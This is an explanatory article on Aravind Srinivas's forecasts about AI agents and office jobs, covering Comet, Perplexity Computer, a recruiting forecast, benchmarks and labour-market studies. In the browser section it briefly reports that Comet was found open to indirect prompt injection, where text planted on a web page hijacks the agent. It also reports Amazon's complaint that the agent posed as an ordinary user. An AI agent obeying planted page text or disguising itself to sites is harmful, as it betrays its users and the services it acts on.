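# Aravind Srinivas on AI, jobs and how workers should adapt

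## Srinivas, Perplexity and the agents it sells

Aravind Srinivas is an AI researcher from Chennai and the co-founder and chief executive of Perplexity, a San Francisco company that sells AI search and AI agents. An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks using other programs and websites, rather than only answering questions. Srinivas completed a doctorate at UC Berkeley, interned at OpenAI and Google's AI labs, and worked full-time at OpenAI for a year before founding Perplexity with three others in 2022, according to *How Aravind Srinivas turned Perplexity AI*, a Fortune profile (Kahn, 2025). Since July 2025, he has often talked about how AI will affect office work. He has forecast that an agent would soon do a recruiter's week of work from one prompt, told people to scroll less and use AI more, and said that displaced workers could start small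 businesses with AI.

### What Perplexity sells

Perplexity's first product, which came out a week after ChatGPT, was what Srinivas calls an "answer engine". The user asks a question, the software searches the web, and a language model writes a short answer with footnotes to the pages it drew on. The founders decided against training their own large model because, according to Kahn, they had no money for it and Srinivas expected models to become a commodity. Perplexity instead pays for access to other companies' models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both now sell agents that compete with Perplexity's.

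Perplexity was a small, loss-making business in early 2025. That March it reported $100 million in annual recurring revenue from subscriptions, sponsored follow-up questions and fees from companies that built its search into their own software. It has since given up on advertising and the mass consumer market and now depends on people who will pay for an agent to do professional work, according to Asplund's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra. Sacra estimated annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $500 million in April 2026. Huxiu's *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026) puts the figure above $750 million by August, up from less than $250 million at the start of the year, and attributes the jump to the agent product Perplexity launched in February. It also reports more than 100 million monthly users, including tens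 of thousands of business customers. In November Srinivas said annualised revenue had just passed $1 billion, according to a wire item carried by Eastmoney, *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026).

These numbers come from the company, its chief executive or outside estimates, though they agree reasonably well. They are decent evidence that people will pay for agents, but revenue is a poor guide to how much human work the agents replace.

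### How a browser agent works

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, on 9 July 2025. The company built it on Chromium, the open-source code underneath Google's Chrome, partly so that new users could bring over their existing set-up. Alex Heath, interviewing Srinivas for The Verge's Decoder podcast in *Perplexity’s CEO on why the browser is AI’s killer app*, remarks that one click moved everything over, including extensions. Srinivas describes this step as onboarding the AI as well as the human, because the agent works through whatever accounts the user is already logged in to.

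One of his examples is an instruction to reorder a magnesium supplement that the user often buys on Amazon. It runs roughly like this:

1. The user types the request into the "sidecar", a panel beside the web page.
2. Comet opens Amazon in a tab. The user is already logged in, so Amazon shows the same order history that the user would see.
3. Comet extracts the page's document object model, the browser's structured description of the text, links, buttons and form fields on a page.
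4. A reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers or acts, runs on Perplexity's servers and picks the next action, such as a click or some typing.
5. The browser performs that action, the page changes, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the agent gets stuck.

If Comet gets stuck, the user takes over in the same window. When Heath asked for the booking page of a particular flight, Comet found it and filled in some of the details but did not book the flight. Srinivas presents this handover as a main attraction of the design. He told Heath that no agent is foolproof, and that in a browser people can watch the agent, stop it and finish the job themselves.

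The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, part of a public database hosted at MIT, confirms that users can follow a log of the agent's actions and can pause or stop it at any time. But its compilers, who tested Comet independently, saw little opportunity to correct the agent while it worked and never saw it ask for approval. Users therefore seem to have regained control mostly when they noticed a problem themselves. Perplexity later announced an update meant to show more of what the agent is doing and to keep it within permissions the user has approved, according to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*. TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* reports that another upgrade raised successful task completion by 23% in Perplexity's internal tests, though that figure is hard to interpret without the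 original success rate.

Srinivas argues that an agent needs context from the user's apps and the ability to act inside them, and that a logged-in browser already supplies both. He had made the same case that spring in The Verge's *Perplexity’s CEO on fighting Google and the coming AI browser war*, where he compared the browser to an operating system that can reach other services through hidden tabs. He saw two main alternatives. OpenAI's Operator agent worked with versions of the user's apps on a remote server, which meant moving logins off the user's machine. The other was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to services such as Notion or GitHub. Srinivas thought MCP was immature because it passed login tokens between machines, it depended on how well each service maintained its connection, and the model still had to work out what to retrieve and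 what to do with it. He still expected Perplexity to use MCP wherever it turned out faster, cheaper or more reliable. Mostly he did not want to wait, complaining that the industry had been talking about agents for two years and nobody had shipped one that worked.

Perplexity also had a business reason to build its browser, Comet. Srinivas conceded to Heath that ChatGPT had probably won everyday chat, and called the browser a bigger and stickier product. Google knows people's habits through Chrome and Gmail, and Kahn reports that Perplexity saw Comet as a way to get similar information.

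Access to the user's logins makes the agent both useful and risky. *Perplexity Comet an enterprise security perspective on the latest AI browser*, a post from the United Nations University, points out that Comet runs with access to every session and credential in the browser, including administrator accounts, and that auditors would attribute its actions to the human user. The AI Agent Index notes that Brave, a rival browser maker, found Comet open to indirect prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page hijacks the agent's instructions. In a complaint excerpted on the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon accuses Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome user inside customers' accounts. Srinivas's argument for the browser rests on the agent using websites exactly as its owner would, which is roughly what Amazon objects to.

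### What Perplexity Computer added, and what it costs

In February 2026 Perplexity launched a second agent, Perplexity Computer, which runs in the cloud and moved most of the work out of the user's browser. Goldman (2026) interviewed Srinivas shortly after the launch for *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*. Computer can keep working on a task for hours or even months, and at launch it directed 19 models. "The orchestration is the product," Srinivas told her. "The model is a tool." Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 coordinated the work and wrote code, Google's Gemini did deep research, and xAI's Grok took small jobs that needed speed.

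The main change for users is that they no longer have to be present while a task runs. Perplexity's *What is Computer?* gives the example of a single request to research five competitors, compare their prices, build a slide deck and email it to the team. Computer searches for the competitors in parallel, makes the comparison table and the slides, and sends them from the user's connected Gmail account. It also remembers earlier sessions, runs jobs on a schedule, and can start work when a condition is met, such as a change in a flight's status.

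Computer is somewhat at odds with Srinivas's 2025 argument against remote servers holding people's logins, since it works from a remote server with authorised connections to Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and hundreds of other services. By 2026 he was criticising OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that typically runs on the user's own machine with broad access to files and passwords. He likened that approach to malware and called an isolated cloud environment safer. Perplexity has since introduced its own version, Personal Computer, which runs on a dedicated Mac mini, links local apps to the company's servers and requires approval for sensitive actions, according to NeuronFeed's *Perplexity expands Computer AI platform across personal and enterprise markets*. His technical arguments are probably best read as a case for whatever Perplexity can ship at the time, as he more or less told Heath.

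Subscription prices have changed little. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed Pro at $20 a month, Enterprise Pro at $40 per user and the new Max plan at $200. Each price still appears either in Pow's *How Much Does Perplexity Pro Cost?*, updated in October 2026, or on Perplexity's website. The change is that Computer runs on credits, at 100 to the dollar. The table combines Perplexity's *Enterprise Pricing and Billing* with its help pages on Perplexity Max and on credits.

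| Plan | Price | Computer credits included |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 a month or $200 a year | 4,000 once, expiring after 30 days |
| Max | $200 a month or $2,000 a year | 10,000 a month, plus 35,000 once |
| Enterprise Pro | $40 a month per user | 500 a month |
| Enterprise Max | $325 a month per user | 15,000 a month |

Perplexity also has a free plan, which does not include Computer. The company estimates that summarising an earnings call costs $1 to $3.50, a branded pitch deck with market sizing about $9 to $23, and a large data-collection project $24 to $98. A Max subscriber's monthly credits cover between one and four of these large projects. Perplexity restores the credits if a task fails because of a fault on its side, but not if the task finishes with a poor result.

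### A seller's forecasts

Srinivas predicts that AI will automate work that his company sells tools to automate, and he does not hide the connection. In the Decoder interview, he suggested that people might pay $20 for an agent to compile a list of engineers to recruit, and he compared that price with the cost of hiring a consultant or full-time employee for the same task. He also imagined an advertiser paying $2,000 for one prompt if it helped bring in a few million. In his account, customers would pay because the agent reliably finished the job to their satisfaction, which is more generous than the refund terms Perplexity eventually adopted.

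The company's marketing makes the same comparison with wages. NeuronFeed reports Perplexity's calculation, based on more than 16,000 queries and benchmarks from McKinsey, Harvard and others, that Computer had saved its internal teams $1.6 million in labour costs and done 3.25 years of work in four weeks. Those figures imply a labour cost of roughly $490,000 a year, which is high even for San Francisco. The savings are the seller's own estimate of what the work would have cost, so they are weak evidence about jobs.

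Perplexity's planned stock market listing gives him a further reason to sound confident, because investors will pay more for a company that sells agents if they expect agents to take over a lot of paid work. In July 2025 he told Heath that going public made little sense before Perplexity reached $1 billion in revenue and some profitability, and guessed that this would happen in 2028 or 2029. He was still planning for 2028 in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings, CNBC reports* (2026). By November, with annualised revenue above $1 billion, he thought 2027 was possible, according to Dobler's *Srinivas* (2026) in the German magazine Dr. Web.

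None of this shows that the forecasts are false. Srinivas also sees more of how agents succeed and fail than most outside commentators, and he has been fairly open about the failures. He told Heath that Comet could not yet do the long recruiting task he was describing. At a University of Chicago event that autumn, written up in the Polsky Center's *Fireside Chat with Perplexity AI’s Aravind Srinivas*, he said that no AI yet provided value people could not live without. His commercial interest seems most likely to distort his predictions about timing. His stated strategy is to release products slightly before they work reliably and wait for better models to make them reliable, so Perplexity needs customers to believe that the improvement is close.

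Other AI executives also had interests of their own, but their forecasts in mid-2025 were quite different. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that May that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said the same month at the Milken Institute's conference that AI would affect every job, and that people would lose work to someone using AI rather than to AI itself. In June, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Neither had changed his position much by January 2026. Amodei restated his warning in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, while Huang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that building AI infrastructure was creating work for electricians and plumbers.

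Both men also have a stake in Perplexity's success. Anthropic supplies models that Computer runs on. Nvidia was already an investor in 2025, and *Perplexity Wants a $30 Billion Valuation Before Its 2028 IPO* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a further investment by Nvidia, whose chips Perplexity buys. All three people profit from wider use of AI, yet one made an alarming forecast, one made a reassuring forecast, and Srinivas made a narrow forecast about a single occupation, which has the advantage of being specific enough to check. Knowing that a forecaster has something to sell therefore doesn't help much in predicting what the forecast will be, let alone whether it will come true.

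### Interviews with Srinivas, by date

- April 2025: Alex Heath, for The Verge's Command Line newsletter
- July 2025: Alex Heath, for The Verge's Decoder podcast
- July 2025: Matthew Berman, for his YouTube channel
- July 2025: Jeremy Kahn, for Fortune (date of publication)
- Autumn 2025: Sanjog Misra, at the University of Chicago's Polsky Center
- February 2026: Sharon Goldman, for Fortune
- March 2026: the All-In podcast
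- June 2026: CNBC

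## The forecast that one prompt would do a recruiter's week of work

Srinivas made this forecast on The Verge's Decoder podcast on 17 July 2025, eight days after Perplexity released Comet. Guest host Alex Heath asked where Comet was struggling, and Srinivas said it was not yet perfect for long-horizon tasks, which have many dependent steps and might take the agent 15 minutes. The forecast came from his example of such a task, which was recruiting.

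### What Srinivas told Heath

The workflow he described to Heath runs roughly like this:

1. Find every engineer who studied at Stanford and has worked at Anthropic at any time.
2. Put them in a Google Sheet with their LinkedIn addresses.
3. Look up their email addresses on ZoomInfo, a database of business contacts.
4. Draft a personalised email to each of them, suggesting a coffee chat.
5. Track the replies and update each person's status in the sheet.
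6. Follow up with the people who respond.
7. Check the user's calendar, resolve any conflicts and book the chat.
8. Send the user a brief before the meeting.

Srinivas thought Comet could already do parts of the first four steps, with the user stitching the parts together. He was "pretty sure" it could do "the entire thing" in six months to a year, which puts the deadline between January and July 2026. The line that made the news, "a recruiter's work worth one week is just one prompt", came after that and ends with the words "sourcing and reach outs". Sourcing means finding possible candidates and their contact details, before anyone interviews them. Steps 5 to 8 came up later, as part of an ambition to make the browser feel more like an operating system, and he gave no date for them. His deadline therefore seems to cover only sourcing and first emails.

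When Heath questioned the speed, Srinivas said he was betting on reasoning models. He said a slightly better one might be enough, "maybe GPT-5, maybe like Claude 4.5, I don't know". He compared this with Perplexity's bet in 2022 that better models would almost eliminate made-up answers. He also said Perplexity would still have to build tests, manage its prompts and train auxiliary models to make everything work with a new model.

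Heath had found Comet "a little brittle". It had left the flight booking half-finished, and when he asked it to list everyone who followed him on X and worked at Meta, it returned one name, though he knew there were many more. It also reported that it couldn't find his last interview with Srinivas while showing a link to it. The Meta request is a small version of step 1, since both require a complete list of people who meet two conditions, and an incomplete list can look complete to someone who doesn't already know the answer. Srinivas replied that the uses Perplexity advertised should mostly work, though not every time, and that he expected to fix this within months.

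Srinivas suggested a price of $20 for this list and said one alternative was to hire "a full-time sourcer whose only job is that". He spoke there of saving the customer three hours, and elsewhere of a recruiter's week. Neither figure looks like a measurement. The price has held up fairly well, since Perplexity's later estimate for a large data-collection project on Computer starts at $24.

### What the headlines added

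Gizmodo's *AI Will Replace Recruiters and Assistants in Six Months* gave only the short end of Srinivas's range, turned a forecast about a task into one about jobs, and added a second occupation. The article itself is more careful and quotes the full "six months to a year". Fast Company Middle East's *Perplexity CEO predicts AI could replace recruiters and assistants* uses "could" instead of "will", and The Free Press Journal's *Perplexity Browser Comet Is Likely To Replace Two Key Job Roles* uses "likely".

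Srinivas did not mention executive assistants on the podcast. The term appears in neither The Verge's edited transcript nor the machine transcript of the audio that accompanies Heath's *Perplexity CEO on why the browser is AI's killer app* (2025). Gizmodo added them, writing that "the same logic applies" to their work, and then quoted Srinivas on tracking replies and booking chats, though he was talking about job candidates. Fast Company Middle East attributed the warning about both roles directly to him. It also reported that he believed Comet could outdo a human assistant at follow-ups, a comparison he doesn't make in either transcript. The journalists' inference is reasonable, since scheduling and briefing are a large part of what assistants do.

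Srinivas's statements that autumn were closer to the headlines. Rahul M (2025) reported in *Comet Browser To Cut Hiring Needs, Companies Will Require Less Employees* that he told CNBC's Squawk Box a company could use Comet to supplement its work "instead of hiring one more person on your team." He also called Comet a "true personal assistant", which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity CEO Says AI Browser Comet Can Replace New Hires* connects with drafting emails and scheduling meetings. This is a vague claim, but it is about employment, because a company that decides not to hire an assistant has one fewer job than it would have had, even though nobody loses a position.

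In the same interview, he valued Comet's productivity gain at about $10,000 a year per user, Ganguly reports in *True personal assistant*. That is far less than a full-time assistant costs in the United States, so the figure fits a tool that does part of a job better than one that replaces a person.

Later in October he made a different argument on the Tiff In Tech podcast. Founderboat's *Aravind Srinivas CEO Perplexity AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that billionaires "have assistants who do this for them". He said Perplexity wanted to give everyone else the same power, and his examples were booking hospital appointments, finding doctors covered by the user's insurance and looking for flight deals. Most people do these tasks themselves, so an agent that takes them over does not displace an assistant.

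### Why long tasks fail

An agent that is good at each step can still be bad at the whole task. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent succeeds at each with probability *p*, the steps are independent and the agent never corrects a mistake. The chance of getting every step right is then *pⁿ*. The following figures are illustrative, not measurements of any agent.

| Number of steps | 95% success per step | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
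|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 25 | 28% | 78% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

This is why Srinivas could expect so much from a "slightly better" model. Raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% takes an agent on a 50-step task from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not.

The formula is too pessimistic because a good agent notices some of its mistakes and tries again. It also counts any error as a failure of the whole task. Suppose the agent finds 40 engineers and needs a correct profile, email address and draft for each, which makes 120 items. At 99% accuracy per item, it has only a 30% chance of a flawless result, but on average it makes just over one mistake, and a recruiter would be happy with that list. Errors matter more in steps 5 to 8, for which Srinivas gave no date. An agent that misreads a reply and books the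 wrong meeting causes a problem for two people.

### How far agents had got when the year ran out

The models he named arrived quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. But Comet was not ready for the recruiting task, which needs LinkedIn, Google Sheets, ZoomInfo and an email account. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study by a Harvard researcher and five Perplexity employees, reports that the agent in use until late October worked in a single web environment. Perplexity gave all users an agent that could work across several tabs on 6 November, about four months into the forecast.

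By March 2026 Srinivas thought agents had become good at long tasks. In an interview with Jason Calacanis for All-In's *Four CEOs on the Future of AI* (2026), he credited this to what appears to be Claude Opus 4.5 (the machine transcript garbles the name). He had asked Perplexity Computer to download every All-In episode, count the public companies mentioned, and compare the mentions with share prices. He said he would previously have had somebody do this as "a week long project". Computer had also prepared his briefing for a meeting with journalists, which is roughly step 8. Calacanis recalled telling Comet to find everybody from a certain company on LinkedIn and put them in a Google Sheet, and was delighted with the result.

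These anecdotes are encouraging, but they come from Srinivas, who sells the product, and a self-described "super fan" to whom Perplexity had given licences. Neither person says how often the agent failed or whether anyone checked its output.

Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) ran a better test, though it did not include recruiting. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, the University of Utah researchers gave several agents 110 office tasks that each required finding information on the live web and turning it into a Google document, spreadsheet or slide deck. They estimate that the tasks would take a person more than two hours on average. A program checked each result on about 25 points, such as whether a figure was correct or a picture was in the right place. Comet, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did best.

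| Type of task | Tasks | Comet completed fully | Checks Comet passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 25 | 3 | 66% |
| Spreadsheets | 45 | 0 | 68% |
| Slide decks | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| All | 110 | 3 | 65% |

No other agent completed any task. The same Claude model passed only 39% of checks when the researchers ran it with open-source browser software, which supports what Srinivas told Heath about the work Perplexity does around the model. But his workflow depends on a spreadsheet, and Comet failed at least one check on each of the 45 spreadsheet tasks. It also failed about a third of the information-retrieval checks, which is a high error rate for a list of people to email.

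The complete-success score is probably a bit harsh. A human expert agreed with the automatic grader on 82% of a sample of checks, and with 25 checks per task, a single wrong mark can turn a success into a failure. Some checks also concern layout that a recruiter wouldn't care about. But Gill and colleagues examined the results and described many of them as practically unusable, including a slide deck that passed 59% of its checks. Comet's mistakes also tend to be concentrated in certain tasks. If they were independent, a 65% pass rate over 25 checks would produce a perfect result about once in 50,000 tasks, but Comet produced three in 110. It apparently handles some tasks well and does very badly on others, so a user who has had one good experience may trust it too much on the next task.

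The study appeared in September 2026, two months after the forecast's outer deadline. It did not test Perplexity Computer, and stronger models than Opus 4.7 have come out since. It is therefore decent evidence about whether Comet met the deadline, but much weaker evidence about what agents can do now.

Srinivas's conditions also left out access to websites, a problem no reasoning model can fix. On Decoder he said Comet searched LinkedIn better than LinkedIn's own premium product did. Eight months later Calacanis complained that LinkedIn and Reddit had become "a little persnickety" about agents, although he was already paying LinkedIn around $50 a month, and asked how negotiations were going. Srinivas would not discuss particular companies, but said Perplexity was happy to work with anyone and would use any official interface a site offered. It sounds as if Perplexity had no such agreement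 with LinkedIn at that point. Without one, a site can block the agent at any time and prevent it from doing step 1, and Amazon's complaint about Comet shows that some sites will object.

The narrow version of the forecast looks partly right. By mid-2026 an agent could probably produce a useful first draft of the list and the emails, at least on websites that didn't block it. Comet still couldn't reliably do "the entire thing" from one prompt without a person checking the spreadsheet. Gizmodo's headline was much less accurate, since companies still employed recruiters and executive assistants in January 2026.

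### Automating the tasks and removing the job

Calacanis went further than Srinivas had. He described founders who advertise a job, let software rank the applicants and email questions to the top ten, and then meet the last two themselves. "The entire recruiting job has been abstracted," he concluded. The next word in the All-In transcript is "Exactly", but it is unclear who said it. The machine-generated speaker labels attribute it to Calacanis, but they also split his voice between two speakers and seem to merge the end of his turn with Srinivas's reply. Either way, Srinivas didn't object, and he went on to talk about the connectors and specific workflows that such a tool needs.

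The founders in this story have automated screening, while Srinivas described sourcing. Together, the two examples cover much of a recruiter's job. But the founders still do the final interviews, and they have presumably worked out what sort of person they need. In a larger company, a recruiter usually helps a manager decide which requirements matter. The recruiter also has to persuade candidates who already have good jobs, negotiate pay, and find out why someone is hesitating. Getting an Anthropic engineer to leave is harder than drafting the cold email, which an agent can do quite easily.

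Whether automating some tasks removes jobs depends on what employers do with the time saved. Suppose ten recruiters spend 40% of their time on sourcing and an agent takes over all of it. Six recruiters could then fill as many vacancies as before, and the company might cut four jobs. It could also keep all ten and fill two-thirds more vacancies, if it has them. Checking the agent's lists would use up some of the gain, and competition would reduce it further. If every company can send personalised emails for $20, good engineers will get far more of them and probably answer fewer, which makes a recruiter they already know more valuable.

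Sourcers are much more exposed to automation than recruiters in general, because building lists is nearly their whole job. Srinivas himself named them when he talked about the $20 fee. Companies that use sourcing as a way into recruiting may also lose some of the junior positions in which people learn the trade. Aneesh Raman, LinkedIn's chief economic opportunity officer, had made that point about entry-level work generally in May 2025, as Fast Company Middle East noted. Employers do sometimes find that they automated too much. Klarna, a payments company that had invested heavily in AI, was preparing to hire more staff so that customers could always reach a person, according to the same article.

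An executive assistant's job is harder to divide into steps. Software can find a free half-hour in two calendars, but an assistant can also ring another assistant to ask for a favour, and knows which meeting the boss would be relieved to cancel and which caller should get through immediately. Often nobody has written this knowledge down, though an agent with access to years of email might pick up some of it.

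People's use of Comet in its first months didn't look much like either occupation. Yang and colleagues classified all the agent requests of 100,000 users between July and October 2025, and found that 55% were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Their categories include searching professional profiles and sending connection requests, but not recruiting itself. The figures understate office work because the researchers left out business accounts, and the data end before the multi-tab upgrade. Still, the figures suggest that early users mostly gave the agent their own homework, shopping and paperwork, which fits what Srinivas said on Tiff In Tech better than what he said on CNBC.

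Calacanis's own firm shows how unclear the effect on jobs can be. The week before the interview, he had told two people in his back office to stop working with OpenClaw and use only Perplexity Computer to automate the office's work. Both were still employed, and their job was now to do this automation.

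## The advice to scroll less and use AI more

Srinivas gave this advice in an interview with Matthew Berman, who makes YouTube videos about AI. The interview came out on 18 July 2025, a day after the Decoder episode. They talked mostly about browsers and Google. Employment is the last topic in the chapter list from Berman's company, Forward Future, and starts about 48 minutes in.

### What he told Berman

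Srinivas said AI tools change every three to six months, while the human race "has never been extremely fast at adapting". He said some people would fail to keep up and lose their jobs. Those "at the frontier of using AIs" would be "way more employable than people who are not", which he called "guaranteed to happen". He therefore advised people to "spend less time doomscrolling on Instagram" and "spend more time using the AIs". He added that he was saying this not "because we want your usage", but because using AI was how people could "add value to the new society".

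The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that using AI more puts a person at the frontier. A person can ask a chatbot for recipes every evening without becoming more employable. The frontier is also a position relative to other people, so not everyone can reach it, even if everyone uses AI more. The promised employability is relative too, since AI users could be far more employable than non-users in a labour market where both struggle to find work.

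The published quotations mostly agree, but outlets differ in what they left out. Storyboard18, an Indian news site, printed the disclaimer about usage with a stray "like" in it, so its version is probably close to the recording. NDTV's *Ditch Instagram, Learn AI Or Get Left Behind* (2025) and Business Today's *'Spend less time doomscrolling on Instagram, more using AI,' warns Perplexity CEO* (2025) omitted the disclaimer. The Free Press Journal's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas Urges Youngsters* quoted the words on either side of it but left it out. Rediff's *'Spend Less Time Doomscrolling On Instagram'* (2025) credited the remarks to Decoder with Nilay Patel, but Patel was on leave and had not hosted Srinivas on that show. Several outlets presented the advice as aimed at young people, though none of the words they quote mention age.

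The coverage was mostly approving. Storyboard18 concluded that the time for passive scrolling was over, while NDTV and Business Today reported the advice alongside forecasts by Amodei and Huang. Neither asked whether someone who sells AI subscriptions was the right person to recommend using more AI.

Srinivas evidently expected that objection, since he denied it before Berman could raise it. The denial is hard to take literally. Business Today's *'Good for the world'* (2025) reports that in February 2025 he had welcomed a user's report of spending more time on Perplexity than on Instagram. But he recommended "the AIs" in general, and he has said that he uses ChatGPT when Perplexity can't do something. His commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, and there is some.

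### The Decoder remark about scrolling

On Decoder, Srinivas had told Heath that people would scroll through social media and watch Netflix or YouTube "even more" because AI would do a lot of their work. He also said one way he wanted the Comet browser to evolve was for users to start several tasks and spend the wait "chilling and scrolling through X" or another site.

The two statements don't strictly conflict, since one is a prediction about how people will use their spare time and the other is advice on how to use it for people who want a job.

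The two versions rest on different ideas of what using AI is like. In the Decoder version, the agent works while the user pays attention to something else, whereas in the Berman version, using AI takes enough effort to set some workers apart. If delegating to an agent becomes easy, employers have little reason to prefer people who can do it. The Decoder version also assumes that workers keep the time they save. A freelancer might, but an employee who finishes a four-hour report in one hour may get three more.

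His comments on the learning curve partly reconcile the two. Heath had found Comet hard to learn, and Srinivas admitted that he was still training himself to use it. He usually checked unread Slack messages by hand, clicking through 50 to 100 channels. He thought most people had tried AI tools without making them part of their daily work. So early users probably did have an advantage in 2025, but it depended on the tools being hard to use, and Perplexity was trying to make them easier.

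### The fuller advice he gave Marina Mogilko

Srinivas gave longer and more conventional advice that September on Marina Mogilko's Silicon Valley Girl podcast, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. Mogilko asked what he would do if he were restarting his career at 18. He thought 18 was too early for people to know their interests, so he would pick something and try to do it well. He said it takes "a year or two" to get really good at programming, maths or anything else, and doing it once gives a person the confidence to take on the next hard thing. He suggested a degree or a software job, starting as an intern if necessary.

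He still recommended a PhD to people who enjoy digging into a subject. Much of his own research no longer matters, he said, but he learned from it how to approach a new topic and ask the right questions. He said he also chose a PhD because American universities fund doctoral students and he couldn't have paid for a master's degree.

He also regretted the hours he had spent on YouTube "just watching useless stuff", and recalled telling Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he wished the site focused more on learning. This regret is a better argument against scrolling than the one he gave Berman, because it doesn't depend on AI. In July 2026 he argued that AI would restore the curiosity that social media had killed, according to Antipov (2026), in *Microsoft создала офисного работника, чтобы продавать больше софта*.

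Srinivas said financial advisers should offer more than portfolio management. He didn't think an adviser who only picks stocks could beat software that reads every analyst's report. One who saves clients tax, moves money around for them or gets them into private funds might still be worth paying. Mogilko pointed out that managing stocks is all an entry-level adviser can do. Srinivas replied that people "need to push further". That doesn't really answer her, because access to private funds comes from contacts and a reputation, which a new adviser doesn't have.

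### Whether AI skills get people hired

The best test of the claim about employability is an experiment by Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), reported in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*. They showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all in Britain and the United States, and asked them which candidate they would interview. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. The researchers randomly varied whether a CV listed AI skills and whether a certificate backed them up.

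When two candidates are otherwise equal, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance by roughly 8 to 15 percentage points. Software engineers gained most, reaching about 72% with a LinkedIn certificate, while graphic designers who listed AI skills without a certificate gained almost nothing. AI skills also helped older applicants. Without them, a candidate of about 60 was chosen over a candidate of about 32 only 30% to 38% of the time, but older software engineers with certificates were chosen close to half the time.

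Because the researchers assigned the skills at random, motivation or a better education can't explain the result. It is good evidence that recruiters like to see AI skills on a CV. It is weaker evidence that those skills make someone "way more employable", since the choices were hypothetical and even the younger candidates had several years of experience. The study also had funding from Microsoft, which sells AI. Self-reported skills helped nearly as much as certificates, so other applicants can easily copy the advantage.

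The benefit also depends on who is hiring. Recruiters who used AI at least weekly chose software engineers with AI skills about 75% of the time. Among recruiters who used it monthly or less, the figure was around 50% to 55% for all three jobs. None of this shows how many hours of practice a person needs, or whether the skills improve their work once they are hired.

The evidence on pay has a bigger selection problem. Job advertisements that ask for AI skills offer about 20% more than comparable ones, according to research that Stephany and colleagues cite. But people with those skills may also be more adaptable or have attended better universities, and the firms that want them may pay more anyway. "AI skills" in such research can also include building AI systems, which few people will learn to do by using AI tools instead of scrolling.

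Not all experiments find a dependable benefit. Stephany and colleagues cite a field experiment, *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, as evidence that the value of listing AI skills depends heavily on context. They also cite research on cover letters in which AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker writers. That helps the weaker writers but makes a polished letter less useful for standing out.

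### Fewer first jobs

Srinivas's advice matters most to people looking for a first job, and their prospects have worsened in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. It divides occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and tracks employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

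Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025, when Srinivas spoke to Berman. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations but didn't push out more of the ones they already employed.

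How much AI contributed is much less certain. The table shows how far, in percentage points, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, after the researchers adjusted for other differences between occupations.

| Adjusted for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
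| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates or remote work makes little difference to the gap, but adjusting for education cuts it by half or more. Of the four figures in the last two rows, only 9.1 is statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. Education could be a separate cause, for instance if the pandemic damaged students' learning. It could also be how AI has its effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't separate the two and don't claim to have measured what AI caused. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

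Lambert and Schindler (2026) are more sceptical. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, they found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because the studies used different data. The disagreement matters for Srinivas's advice because learning to use AI won't help juniors much if employers have stopped hiring them for some other reason.

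A rough calculation shows how far an edge helps when there are fewer openings. In the CV experiment, an AI certificate from a technology company gave a candidate a 62% chance against an equal rival, leaving the rival 38%. Suppose employers then cancel 19% of interviews. (The payroll figure measures jobs, not interviews, so this is only an illustration.)

| Who lists AI skills | First candidate's chance | Second candidate's chance |
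|---|---|---|
| Neither, before the cut | 50% | 50% |
| Neither, after the cut | 40% | 40% |
| Only the first, after the cut | 50% | 31% |
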